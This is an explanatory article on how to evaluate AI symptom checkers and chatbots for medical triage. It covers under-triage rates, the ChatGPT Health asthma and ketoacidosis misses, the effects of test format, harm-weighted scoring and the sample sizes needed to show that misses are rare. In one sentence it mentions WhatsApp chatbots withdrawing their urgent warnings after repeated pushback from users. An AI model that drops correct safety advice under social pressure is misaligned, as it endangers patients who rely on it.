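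Comparisons between software and nurses can mislead when the figures come from different groups of patients. For example, a company whose checker was safe for 95% of all its users could claim that it outperformed nurses by citing their 46%. A critic could make the opposite claim by comparing a chatbot that recognised 80% of simulated emergencies with the nurses' 97%.

*Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008) reports some of the worst figures for human triage. People posing as patients rang 17 out-of-hours centres in the Netherlands. Staff chose the right level of care in 58% of calls and underestimated the urgency in 41%. They asked only 21% of the questions that experts had agreed were obligatory, so evidently people, as well as language models, can fail to ask about danger signs.

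Studies of real patients found lower rates. Nguyen and colleagues collected several studies of out-of-hours phone lines, where staff underestimated urgency for 17% and 19% of patients in the Netherlands and for 10% and 12% in Belgium. In emergency departments, where nurses can see the patient, the range was 5% to 23%. Some of Nguyen's team worked for eConsult or for Your.MD, another symptom-checker company, and a high human error rate makes both firms look better by comparison. The team still concluded that the evidence was not enough to recommend an acceptable error rate for checkers.

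More medical training doesn't necessarily mean less under-triage. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), doctors listened to 1,294 recorded calls in Denmark and counted only clinically relevant under-triage. The rate was 7.3% for GPs, 6.1% for other doctors and 3.7% for nurses, who used decision-support software.

The human rates overlap with the 2% to 17.2% for symptom checkers, but the patients and the definitions of an error differ too much to show that the two are equally safe. The human studies also cover out-of-hours lines and emergency departments, while My NHS GP would often replace a receptionist or GP sorting requests at a surgery during the day. They therefore provide no baseline for a claim that the tool is no worse than the staff it would replace.

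Hospital triage models have an easier task because they can usually use measurements such as pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level. Even for these models, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) found that good predictions of which patients would deteriorate had not yet been shown to improve outcomes.

### Why a nurse's decision is a weak reference standard

Suppose that 100 people with emergencies contact a service and its nurses recognise 89 of them, the average for urgent real callers in the review by Huibers and colleagues. Researchers then test two programs, using the nurses' decisions as the reference standard. The first program makes the same decisions as the nurses, so it misses 11 emergencies but has a measured sensitivity of 100%. The second program recognises all 100 emergencies and also has a measured sensitivity of 100%, but the researchers would count 11 of its correct decisions as over-triage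 and rank it below the first.

Patients may also describe different symptoms to a nurse than to the software. In the Finnish study, patients answered Omaolo's questions first and then spoke to the nurse, who saw Omaolo's recommendation only after making a decision. In 19 cases, the nurse then wanted to change the decision and chose a level of urgency closer to Omaolo's. The nurses often explained that the patient had reported different symptoms to the software. Liu and colleagues add that some nurses may have chosen a level of urgency partly because the patient needed a sick note.

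Doctors' judgments are an imperfect standard for assessing triage. A treating doctor has examined the patient and may have test results, so a reasonable triage decision can look wrong in light of the final diagnosis, or a careless one can look right. Doctors who read only what the patient reported avoid that hindsight, but they often disagreed in the Swiss panels. Ilicki and colleagues cite a review of emergency triage that concluded there is probably no correct answer for an individual patient.

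That is a good reason to score triage on outcomes across large groups of patients. It may be impossible to say whether one person with chest pain should have been seen in two hours or four. But if people the software told to stay home have more heart attacks in the following days than similar people nurses told to stay home, the difference needs explaining.

### What a fair comparison would require

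For a fair comparison, software and staff need to assess the same kinds of patients. The surest way to do this is to assign people at random to one or the other when they first contact a service. If both assess every patient, the second hears answers the patient has already rehearsed. The study also needs to include people at home who haven't yet decided to seek care, and patients with chest pain and several illnesses. Even recent studies tend to use easier settings. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* (2026), for example, tests an app on walk-in hospital patients whose circulation is stable.

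Researchers should rate symptom checkers and nurses on the same scale and publish the full grid, showing how many patients at each true level of urgency received each kind of advice. Chan and colleagues published such a grid, so readers can find the 23 patients missing from their 2% and decide whether the omission matters. Readers can't do that with a single percentage labelled "safe". The grid also shows over-triage.

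Researchers should judge triage decisions against records of what happened to patients afterwards. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) did this with English data in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, comparing the decisions in 98,946 urgent care calls with patients' emergency department visits and hospital admissions over the next 24 hours. An NHS 111 call handler had assessed each patient first, and then a clinician had. Researchers could evaluate AI-first triage in much the same way.

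Attendance alone would still be a misleading measure, as it was in San Francisco. People whom the software sends to A&E are more likely to go there, whether or not they need to, so its advice can look correct even when it is wrong. Better measures would be serious diagnoses, treatments that only a hospital can give, and deaths. Researchers would also need to look beyond 24 hours, since a blood clot or an infection may take longer to become apparent. For disputed cases, doctors could review the records without knowing whether a person or a program did the triage.

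The comparison for My NHS GP has to start before the national rollout is complete, because practices without the tool will be much harder to find afterwards. Practices that have not yet adopted it can show how many emergencies receptionists, nurses and GPs miss today.

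## What tests of chatbots show, and whether they predict real use

None of the four studies that Alamoudi and colleagues found covered chatbots, so most figures for chatbots come from vignettes, which are written cases with an agreed correct answer. In several vignette tests published in 2026, chatbots under-triaged from about 5% to more than 50% of emergencies. In two large studies from the same year, members of the public used the chatbots, and the results give reason to doubt that vignette scores predict how chatbots perform with real patients.

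### A stress test of ChatGPT Health

A team led from Mount Sinai in New York put 960 questions to ChatGPT Health between 9 and 11 January 2026, days after OpenAI launched it (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one giving only symptoms and history and the other adding measurements such as blood tests. The team then varied four details in these 60 vignettes: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether family or friends had played the symptoms down, and whether something made it hard to get care. Each detail had two options, so every vignette had 16 variants.

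The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of care: monitoring the problem at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. The prompt contained instructions to use only the information in the message, and to choose a level even if the chatbot would normally ask questions first. Three doctors on the team had set the correct answers using published guidelines. Half the vignettes had a single correct answer, and for the other half the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

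In cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the urgency scale. It was right for 93% of patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 77% of those who needed one within 24 to 48 hours. It was right for only 35% of patients who could stay at home and 48% of emergencies, and its errors on the other 52% of emergencies made headlines.

Some of the errors in mild cases would not trouble many patients. By the team's standard, a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding could monitor it at home, but ChatGPT Health advised something more urgent in 31 of 32 responses.

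### Thirty-three misses in two illnesses

The emergency department was the single correct answer in only two of the original scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Each scenario had two versions, and each version had 16 variants, which produced 64 responses in total. The 52% figure is 33 of those 64.

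One of the journal's reviewers questioned the small sample size. In response, the team tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies, and it got all four right.

| Emergency | Responses | Told to see a doctor within 24–48 hours instead |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke | 32 | 0 |
| Anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction) | 32 | 0 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 32 | 0 |
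| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 32 | 0 |

Across all six illnesses, the chatbot missed 33 of 192 cases, or 17%. That figure depends on the mix of cases, since more asthma cases would raise it and more strokes would lower it. It is therefore no better than 52% as an estimate of the chatbot's general miss rate. The team also ran the additional cases on 27 January, and OpenAI might have changed the model by then.

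The same reviewer pointed out that the variants hardly changed the chatbot's answers, so these were not really 960 separate tests. Another reviewer thought the proposed title's reference to "consumer-facing artificial intelligence" was too broad for a test of one product, and the published title names only ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues' published exchange with the reviewers makes the study much easier to interpret than the headline figure does.

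The kinds of emergency that ChatGPT Health missed are more useful to know than the miss rate. It recognised emergencies with unmistakable symptoms but not the asthma attack, where the danger lay in how the illness was developing. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief. The chatbot repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, but a patient who waits until speech becomes difficult may have little time to get help.

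In the ketoacidosis scenario, the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 responses based on symptoms alone, but in only 11 of 16 when it also had blood results and vital signs. Its explanations for the five misses mention reassuring findings, such as normal potassium. Five misses in one scenario are weak evidence, but a triage tool with access to medical records will receive many normal results, so its makers should test whether those results make it more likely to miss emergencies.

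### What the odds ratio of 11.7 measures

In vignettes with two acceptable answers, the odds that ChatGPT Health's advice differed from the baseline answer were 11.7 times as high when a friend had said the symptoms were nothing (margin of error 3.7 to 36.6). The advice differed in 32 of 240 responses with the friend's comment and 8 of 240 without it. Those counts give a crude odds ratio of about 4.5, which rises to 11.7 in a statistical model that allows for differences between cases. The ratio measures any change in advice, so it does not show that ChatGPT Health was 12 times as likely to miss an emergency, although news reports could easily give that impression.

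Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent. Only three of the 480 responses to these vignettes recommended less urgent care than the doctors considered safe. Where there was a single correct answer and the patient needed prompt care, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13% of patients with the comment and 18% without it, a difference that chance could explain.

The result does show that an irrelevant opinion can affect borderline decisions. One such case was a swollen calf after a long flight, for which the doctors accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For a patient like Alex, a friend's remark could affect which advice he gets. The test put the remark in a single message and did not include the repeated pushback that made the WhatsApp chatbots withdraw their warnings.

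The team found no significant effect of race or sex, but there were too few misses to rule one out. For Black patients, the results are compatible with anything from half the odds of under-triage to more than seven times the odds.

### A crisis message that came and went

ChatGPT Health can display a "Help is available" banner with a link to the American suicide helpline. In the original test, one patient had suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results.

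Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without measurements. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. It never appeared for two of the three patients who had a method in mind, but it appeared in 23 of 32 responses for a patient who had none.

The banner is separate from the chatbot's written advice, which was usually urgent enough. In the single-answer psychiatric vignettes, only one of ChatGPT Health's 64 responses under-triaged the patient. But a hazard log might list such a banner as a control for suicide risk, and the results show why the team would need to test the banner itself. A tester who tried only the first patient's case, with no test results included, would have concluded that the banner worked every time.

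### OpenAI's reply and an attempt at replication

According to Pulse, OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect typical use of ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model. OpenAI also says the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). That disclaimer resolves little, because OpenAI also advertised advice on how urgently to see a clinician. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a new test of triage by chatbots, cites an American poll in which 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician.

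Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that real use would probably produce at least as many errors, since patients give less complete information than vignettes contain. But they had no data on real use, and their prompt also stopped the chatbot from asking for missing information.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the prompt affected triage. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the variations, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had the cases rewritten in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose instead of choosing a letter. Two LLMs then assigned each prose answer to one of the four levels. On the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, the under-triage rate depended heavily on the format.

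| How the researchers put the case | How the model answered | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Prose | 35% |
| Patient's words | Prose | 50% |
| Patient's words | One of four letters only | 21% |

Most of the answers behind the 50% were less alarming than the score suggests, even though it looks like a replication of the original 52%. For the asthma patient without measurements, the models typically advised being seen the same day, within hours. For ketoacidosis without blood results, they advised checking glucose and ketones and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The scale has no level for "today", so the LLMs scoring the answers put them under "24 to 48 hours".

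Whether those answers were safe depends partly on what the patient would have done next, such as checking their ketones or going to bed. A test that stops after one reply cannot measure this. Across all the cases, 60% of prose answers made more urgent care conditional on information the model did not have, and 37% included a direct question.

Doctors also disagree about the correct answer for the asthma patient. The doctor who checked Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results did not think the case clearly required the emergency department. If that doctor is right, 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses may not have been misses. But this was one doctor's view against that of three who had worked from asthma guidelines, so it would be unwise to dismiss the misses because of it.

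The test format can raise or lower the rate. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used an asthma case they had created themselves. Three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of attempts when they had to choose a letter, but in every attempt when they answered freely. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers blamed the test format, "not model capability". They have since changed this to "not only model capability", and they acknowledge that their experiments cannot fully separate the two.

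Other results suggest that the model matters too. GPT-5.2, given the original prompt, recommended emergency care in all 16 variants of the asthma case without measurements, whereas ChatGPT Health had done so in one. Ramaswamy and colleagues' study log lists ChatGPT Health's model as the smaller GPT-5-mini. But a newer model isn't necessarily safer, because Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in only seven of the 16. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia.

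OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the original benchmark. All of its misses came from the versions without measurements (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*).

A company could therefore improve its reported sensitivity by choosing a favourable answer format, without making its product safer. A safety case should use results from the product as patients see it, and show how much the reported sensitivity changes when the wording or scoring changes.

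### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the models behind 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 112 psychiatric cases ranging from routine problems to emergencies. The models under-triaged the patient in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies, or 5.5%, with an uncertainty range of 1.8% to 15.9%. Fifty clinicians also rated the cases, and the under-triage rate was 8.1% when their ratings determined which cases were emergencies.

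Individual models differed widely from the average. Seven of the 15 caught every case that the clinicians clearly agreed was an emergency, while Llama 4 Maverick caught only 69% of them. The models often missed patients who were in danger but showed no suicidal intent or violence. In one case, a confused elderly man with hypothermia and a head injury had wandered onto a dual carriageway on a freezing night. Two models chose the label "within 24 to 48 hours" even though their written advice was to get him to hospital immediately. Software that routes patients by label would delay his care despite that correct advice.

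The models also gave high confidence ratings for all 23 misses, so referring low-confidence cases to a clinician would have caught none of them.

All the other errors were over-triage. When patients needed an assessment within a week, the models chose something more urgent 80% of the time. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the models ranked cases by urgency fairly well but set the thresholds between levels in different places. Adjusting the thresholds for each model raised average accuracy from 51% to 68% on reworded versions of the same cases, with no increase in missed emergencies. A developer may be able to reduce unnecessary referrals in the same way, but would first have to check that the new thresholds worked on unfamiliar cases.

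The test was easier for the models than a real conversation would be. An LLM wrote each patient's message and included every fact needed to judge the urgency, so the models did not have to ask for anything. The typical message was 564 words long, and someone in a psychiatric crisis is unlikely to write such a thorough account. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health chatbot, and a third is a contractor there.

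### The same chatbots with people typing

In a randomised trial from Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when ordinary people describe a medical problem to a chatbot. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls it the largest study of its kind. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the British public detailed medical scenarios, including symptoms, lifestyle and medical history. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling a GP or going to urgent care. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used any other method they liked, such as an internet search.

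Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that models given medical scenarios directly identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often gave the chatbots incomplete or incorrect information, and the chatbots sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information in return (Nature Asia, 2026). As in the emergencies that AI interviews miss, a fact might not reach the model, or good advice might not affect the person's decision.

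The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is in naming conditions, which people don't need to do to get the right care. Someone who has never heard of a pulmonary embolism can still go to A&E. The 44% figure is more relevant to triage, but it is not an under-triage rate because it counts unnecessary hospital trips as errors alongside dangerous delays.

Nobody in the trial was ill. A participant who has read about a sudden headache may forget to say it was sudden, while a person in pain might mention that first. Real patients may also be frightened or confused, or may not realise that a symptom is important. The trial cannot show which of these differences matters more.

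The models tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and there seems to be no published repeat with current ones. Newer models know more medicine, but the older ones already knew enough to identify almost every condition. It matters more whether newer models are better at drawing out a history and making sure that people understand the advice. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 interview simulated patients, it obtained only about two-thirds of the available facts, which suggests that history-taking is still a problem.

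The trial also found that existing benchmarks and simulated conversations failed to predict the difficulties real users had. A company that cites a high vignette score or good results with simulated patients therefore still has to show that people can use its product.

### A chatbot that asks first

A study of SymptomAI, a research system from Google, provides the best evidence that a better interview helps people who really have symptoms (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, *SymptomAI*, 2026). The researchers offered the system through the Fitbit app in the United States, and 13,917 participants completed at least one conversation. All used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five sets of instructions for the model.

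With one set, the user led the conversation, much as with an ordinary chatbot. With two others, the model worked through a doctor's standard questions, such as when the symptoms began, how bad they were and what made them worse. With the remaining two, it chose its own questions but had to keep asking for several turns. The researchers compared the five diagnoses the model considered most likely with the diagnosis participants later reported receiving from a clinician.

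All four interviewing methods were more accurate than the user-led conversations, by about 28% on average. The reported diagnosis was in the top five 77.5% of the time with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors who read the same conversations were less accurate than SymptomAI, but they could not ask questions of their own.

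The benefit came from instructions alone, which any developer can change, and it appeared among people describing their own symptoms. But Breda and colleagues measured whether the diagnosis was correct, not whether the chatbot judged urgency correctly. If a patient was having a heart attack, a list of five diagnoses that ranked it fourth would count as correct even if the chatbot advised rest. They also did not test whether users understood the result or acted on it, and many of the Oxford participants went wrong at those steps.

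The results may leave out the patients a triage tool is most likely to fail. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a usable diagnosis from a clinician. Someone the software had falsely reassured might never have seen a clinician, and someone who became seriously ill might not have answered a survey two weeks later. The researchers also excluded conversations with too little information for a plausible diagnosis. That makes sense when comparing diagnoses, but in triage those are the conversations in which the software most needs to ask another question or get help.

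Only 5% of participants were 70 or over, and everyone used a Fitbit account. Accuracy was similar (72.6%) in a second group drawn from the general population, although those participants described their symptoms in a structured survey.

### What a test needs in order to predict real use

Sivanathan and colleagues want tests that withhold information, weigh errors by harm, and use simulated patients whose results match those of real patients. The studies above suggest how a developer could run such tests.

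For a test patient to withhold information, the team needs to write down not only the illness in each case but also what the patient mentions unprompted, what they reveal if asked, and what they misunderstand or get wrong. Alex doesn't mention his calf until asked, and he might also deny being breathless because he blames his poor fitness.

A good first reply in such a test will not always contain a disposition. *CARE-Bench* points out that the best response to a vague complaint may be a targeted question and a brief safety warning. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes checking whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan and leaves a useful summary for the clinician who takes over. Sivanathan and colleagues would also count how many turns the software needs to reach a safe disposition, which would penalise asking 30 questions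 before sending a patient with a stroke to hospital.

The simulated patient's answers can come from a script or from another LLM. Fraile Navarro and colleagues favour scripts because they present every model with the same patient. But a script may have no answer to an unexpected question, and an LLM may invent one or deny a symptom that the record doesn't mention. A team could use scripts for the facts that determine urgency and an LLM for everything else.

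Scoring by harm can reverse the ranking of two products. Suppose 1,000 people contact a service and ten have emergencies. Suppose also that a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to A&E, as in the earlier example of Alex's possible clot.

| | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary trips to A&E | Correct decisions | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 3 | 20 | 97.7% | 320 |
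| Chatbot B | 1 | 120 | 87.9% | 220 |
| Sending everyone to A&E | 0 | 990 | 1.0% | 990 |

Chatbot A makes far fewer errors, but Chatbot B does less harm. Sending everyone to A&E does the most harm, so the score doesn't simply reward caution. B does less harm than A only if a missed emergency is more than 50 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, so the team should choose and publish the weight before seeing the results. The team should also penalise longer delays more heavily, because with only four levels, a patient told to be seen within hours can receive the same score as one told to wait two days.

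To make simulated patients realistic, researchers first need to compare them with real people. Breda and colleagues are releasing anonymised SymptomAI conversations to qualified researchers, who could use them to check how much information people volunteer and how they phrase it. Real people may write far less than the simulated patients in existing tests. Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated patients typically wrote 564 words in one message, while Breda and colleagues required at least ten words from the user across an entire conversation.

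The mix of illnesses in a test also needs checking. ChatGPT Health had a perfect record on strokes but a poor one on asthma, so a test made up of textbook emergencies such as stroke could easily miss the weakness.

To find out whether the simulation predicts real results, a team could use it to test three versions of its software that real patients have already used, and for which the team has counted the missed emergencies. If the simulation ranked the versions in the same order and gave similar miss rates, the team would have some reason to trust it with a fourth version. If it showed 2% of emergencies missed when the true figure was 6%, the simulated patients might be too forthcoming or their illnesses too typical. The team could adjust them, but would then have to check the new simulation against different real patients, because the adjustments might only fit the old results.

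Data for this kind of check are scarce. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 519 evaluations of medical LLMs, only 5% of which used data from real patient care. Supervised clinic studies could provide more data if they don't exclude emergencies.

In the meantime, developers could repeat the Oxford trial with their own products. Members of the public can safely act out a heart attack or a blood clot, and they make mistakes that a simulated patient may not. The researchers could tell them only what a patient would notice, instead of giving them a full medical history, and score what they decide to do. Such a trial could reveal a confusing interview or a misleading warning before anyone who is ill relies on the product, but it would not measure how often real patients are harmed.

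## How many patients it takes to show that misses are rare

The imaginary service conducts a million interviews a year, and 1% of its callers have an emergency. Suppose its software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, which means that it correctly leaves 90% of the people without an emergency below emergency level. Its first 100,000 interviews would turn out like this:

| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
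|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to A&E | 950 | 9,900 | 10,850 |
| Given less urgent advice | 50 | 89,100 | 89,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

If 1% of 100,000 people have an emergency, that is 1,000 people. The software recognises 95% of them, or 950, and misses 50. It also raises a false alarm for 10% of the other 99,000, or 9,900. Of the 10,850 people it sends to A&E, only 950, or about 9%, have an emergency.

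False alarms outnumber true ones by ten to one because the service has 99 callers without an emergency for every caller with one. Overall accuracy doesn't help judge such a service, because software that told everybody to stay at home would be right 99% of the time, compared with 90% for this software.

About one in 1,800 of the people who received less urgent advice was a missed case, so a reviewer who read 500 of their interviews, chosen at random, would have a three in four chance of finding no misses.

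In the Canadian study by Chan and colleagues, emergencies made up about 3% of visits in the hospital waiting rooms and 0.3% in the family practices. If the same software were used in both, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, 23% of the people it sent to A&E from the hospital waiting rooms would have an emergency, compared with 3% from the family practices. A company that tests its product in a hospital therefore can't assume that its referrals will be right as often when people use it at home.

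The same arithmetic applies to doctors. In *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score*, GPs assessing chest pain in urgent primary care urgently referred 157 patients, of whom 26 (17%) died or had a heart attack or another major cardiac event within six weeks. Nearly 5% of all the patients had such an event. Emergencies are rarer in the imaginary service, so equally accurate triage there would produce a lower share of true emergencies among referrals. Some of the GPs' other referrals were probably justified too, since the study also recorded seven blood clots in the lungs and a torn aorta. A low share of true emergencies among referrals therefore doesn't prove that triage is bad.

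### When a 1% chance is enough

How many false alarms a service should accept depends on how much worse a miss is. Let C_over be the harm from a needless trip to A&E, C_under the harm from a missed emergency, and p the probability that a patient has an emergency.

If the software sends the patient to A&E, the trip is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_under. Sending the patient does less harm when

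p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over

Gathering the terms that contain p on one side gives the escalation threshold:

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless trip, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%.

The rule also works in reverse, so a threshold implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In the same way, a triage company whose software sends people to A&E only when the risk exceeds 10% is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a needless trip. A buyer can ask for the threshold and calculate the ratio, even if the company never wrote one down.

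In the hypothetical service, 1% of callers have an emergency, so before the first question the average caller's risk is exactly at the 1% threshold. The software needs answers that lower the estimated risk before it can tell anyone to wait. If an interview breaks off after two vague answers, a person should take over.

The ratio also determines how much specificity the makers should give up for higher sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 95% to 99% would prevent 40 misses in 100,000 interviews. At 99 needless trips per miss prevented, that would justify up to 3,960 more needless trips, so the makers should let specificity fall from 90% to 86% if necessary, but no further.

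All this assumes that the software's probabilities are right. About one in 100 of the patients it gives a 1% risk should have an emergency, and checking that takes thousands of patients. Many chatbots give only a label, not a probability, and a model's stated confidence may not pass this check. The burden of a needless trip also varies. It is greater for a frail patient at three in the morning than for someone who lives next to the hospital, and it rises for everybody when A&E is full.

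### No misses so far

Suppose triage software misses none of the 300 emergencies in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because software that misses one emergency in 500 would get through 300 without a miss more than half the time.

Let r be the rate at which the software misses emergencies. The chance of recognising one emergency is 1 − r, and the chance of recognising n in a row is (1 − r)^n. By convention, statisticians take the highest plausible r to be the value at which n emergencies in a row would be recognised only 5% of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 cases, 3/n is close enough. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut, known as the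 rule of three, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

| Emergencies tested, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate | Interviews needed if 1% are emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 26 | 11% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 |

The top row applies to the Canadian symptom checker, which recognised all ten emergencies in its study. Chan and colleagues sized the study to measure performance on urgent problems, which are more common, and they state that it "was not powered for emergencies". At the rate they observed, they would have needed about 17,000 patients to include 300 emergencies.

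The second row applies to a test of LLMs in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026). Six models read 300 messages that people had sent to an online medical service and assigned each one to self-care, a routine visit, a clinician's review within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. Four of the models placed none of the 26 emergencies two or more levels too low.

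Zhou and Li report this rate of severe under-triage as zero, with an uncertainty range of zero to zero. They calculated the range by drawing random samples from their own results, and a sample drawn from 26 successes can contain only successes. The exact upper limit is 11%. However, they warn that the zero is "not a deployment-level safety guarantee", and they conclude that none of the models is ready to triage patients without human review.

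The zero also depends on what counts as severe. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most accurate model overall, sent 17 of the 26 emergencies to emergency care, a sensitivity of 65% by the usual definition, and the other nine to a review within 24 to 48 hours. The sample may also have been easy. To find enough emergencies, Zhou and Li searched for alarming words in the patients' messages and for doctors' replies that urged immediate care. This method tends to miss patients who describe their emergencies mildly.

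### What 300 emergencies leave out

A test with 300 emergencies can show a miss rate below 1% only if the software misses none of them. Software that truly misses 0.5% of emergencies, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. With one miss, the company needs a total of 473 emergencies to show a rate below 1%, and with two it needs 628.

Meer and colleagues, a Swiss team that tested a symptom checker on hospital patients, decided in advance that the upper limit for the rate of hazardous under-triage had to be below 1%. They calculated that they needed 2,185 patients to have an 80% chance of showing this if the true rate was 0.5%. They recruited more than that, found no hazardous cases under their original criterion, and reported an upper limit of 0.118%.

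But that limit is a share of all patients, whereas a miss rate is a share of emergencies. If, for illustration, 200 of the Swiss patients had emergencies, the limit would be about 1.5% of emergencies. The choice of denominator matters even more for a service used at home. In the imaginary service, 1% of users have emergencies, so software that told everyone to rest would miss every emergency yet come close to meeting a limit of 1% of all patients. Applied to emergencies, the Swiss calculation requires 2,185 of them, or nearly 220,000 interviews with unselected patients.

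The two rates can differ widely. The GPs who assessed chest pain did not urgently refer six of the 32 patients who had a major cardiac event. Those six were 19% of the patients who had an event, but 1.2% of the patients whom the GPs did not refer urgently.

A low average miss rate can also hide a higher rate for one illness, as it did with asthma for ChatGPT Health. If heart attacks make up 5% of the imaginary service's emergencies, its makers need 600,000 interviews to see 300 heart attacks. They can't reach 300 by testing near-identical versions of one vignette. After a major change of model, they must also start the count again unless they can show that the old results still apply.

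Drug companies work under similar rules. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials, and they can also do this separately by age group or sex. Regulatory guidance advises them against using spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is. eConsult's safety case used its count of incident reports in much the same way.

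### Where the emergencies can come from

Vignettes are the easiest cases to obtain. A team can write 300 emergencies in a few weeks and run them overnight, but the resulting limit on the miss rate applies only to emergencies like those. Because the team also chose how many of the cases were emergencies, the test can't show what share of real referrals would be needless. Vignettes are better for ruling software out. Three misses in 50 varied emergencies would be enough to reject a claim that the software misses no more than 1% of such cases.

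Silent running tests the software on real patients without putting them at risk, because nobody sees or acts on its dispositions. Cotte, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients*, tested the Ada app this way at a German emergency department. They excluded patients whom the triage nurse had placed in the two most urgent groups, because those patients had to see a doctor within ten minutes and had no time for the app. This was right for the patients, but it meant the study could not measure how often Ada misses the most serious emergencies.

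A much larger project under way in England uses Patchs, an online form that many GP practices have. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care* lists an expected 226,821 patients. Researchers at the University of Manchester will build several new models, one of them an LLM, and run the best one "in the background" at practices that have AI triage switched off. They will then install the new version at practices that already use AI triage. If 1% of the patients had emergencies, the project would include about 2,270 emergencies, spread over several stages. Its main weakness is that it scores the AI against clinicians' decisions, which can be wrong.

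Patchs can run silently because it reads a message the patient has already written, but software that conducts its own interview needs somebody to answer its questions. Testing it silently would mean interviewing patients twice, and the sickest would be the least likely to agree.

A cluster-randomised trial can show whether patients follow the advice and whether they end up healthier, which vignettes and silent running cannot. It randomly assigns whole practices, rather than individual patients, to use the software or carry on as before, because patients at the same practice share staff and an inbox. But patients within a practice tend to resemble one another, so 1,000 patients from two practices provide less information than 1,000 from 50. In a stepped-wedge trial, a variant of this design, every site starts with the old system and switches to the new one at a randomly chosen time. This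 suits a health service that has already decided to introduce the software everywhere.

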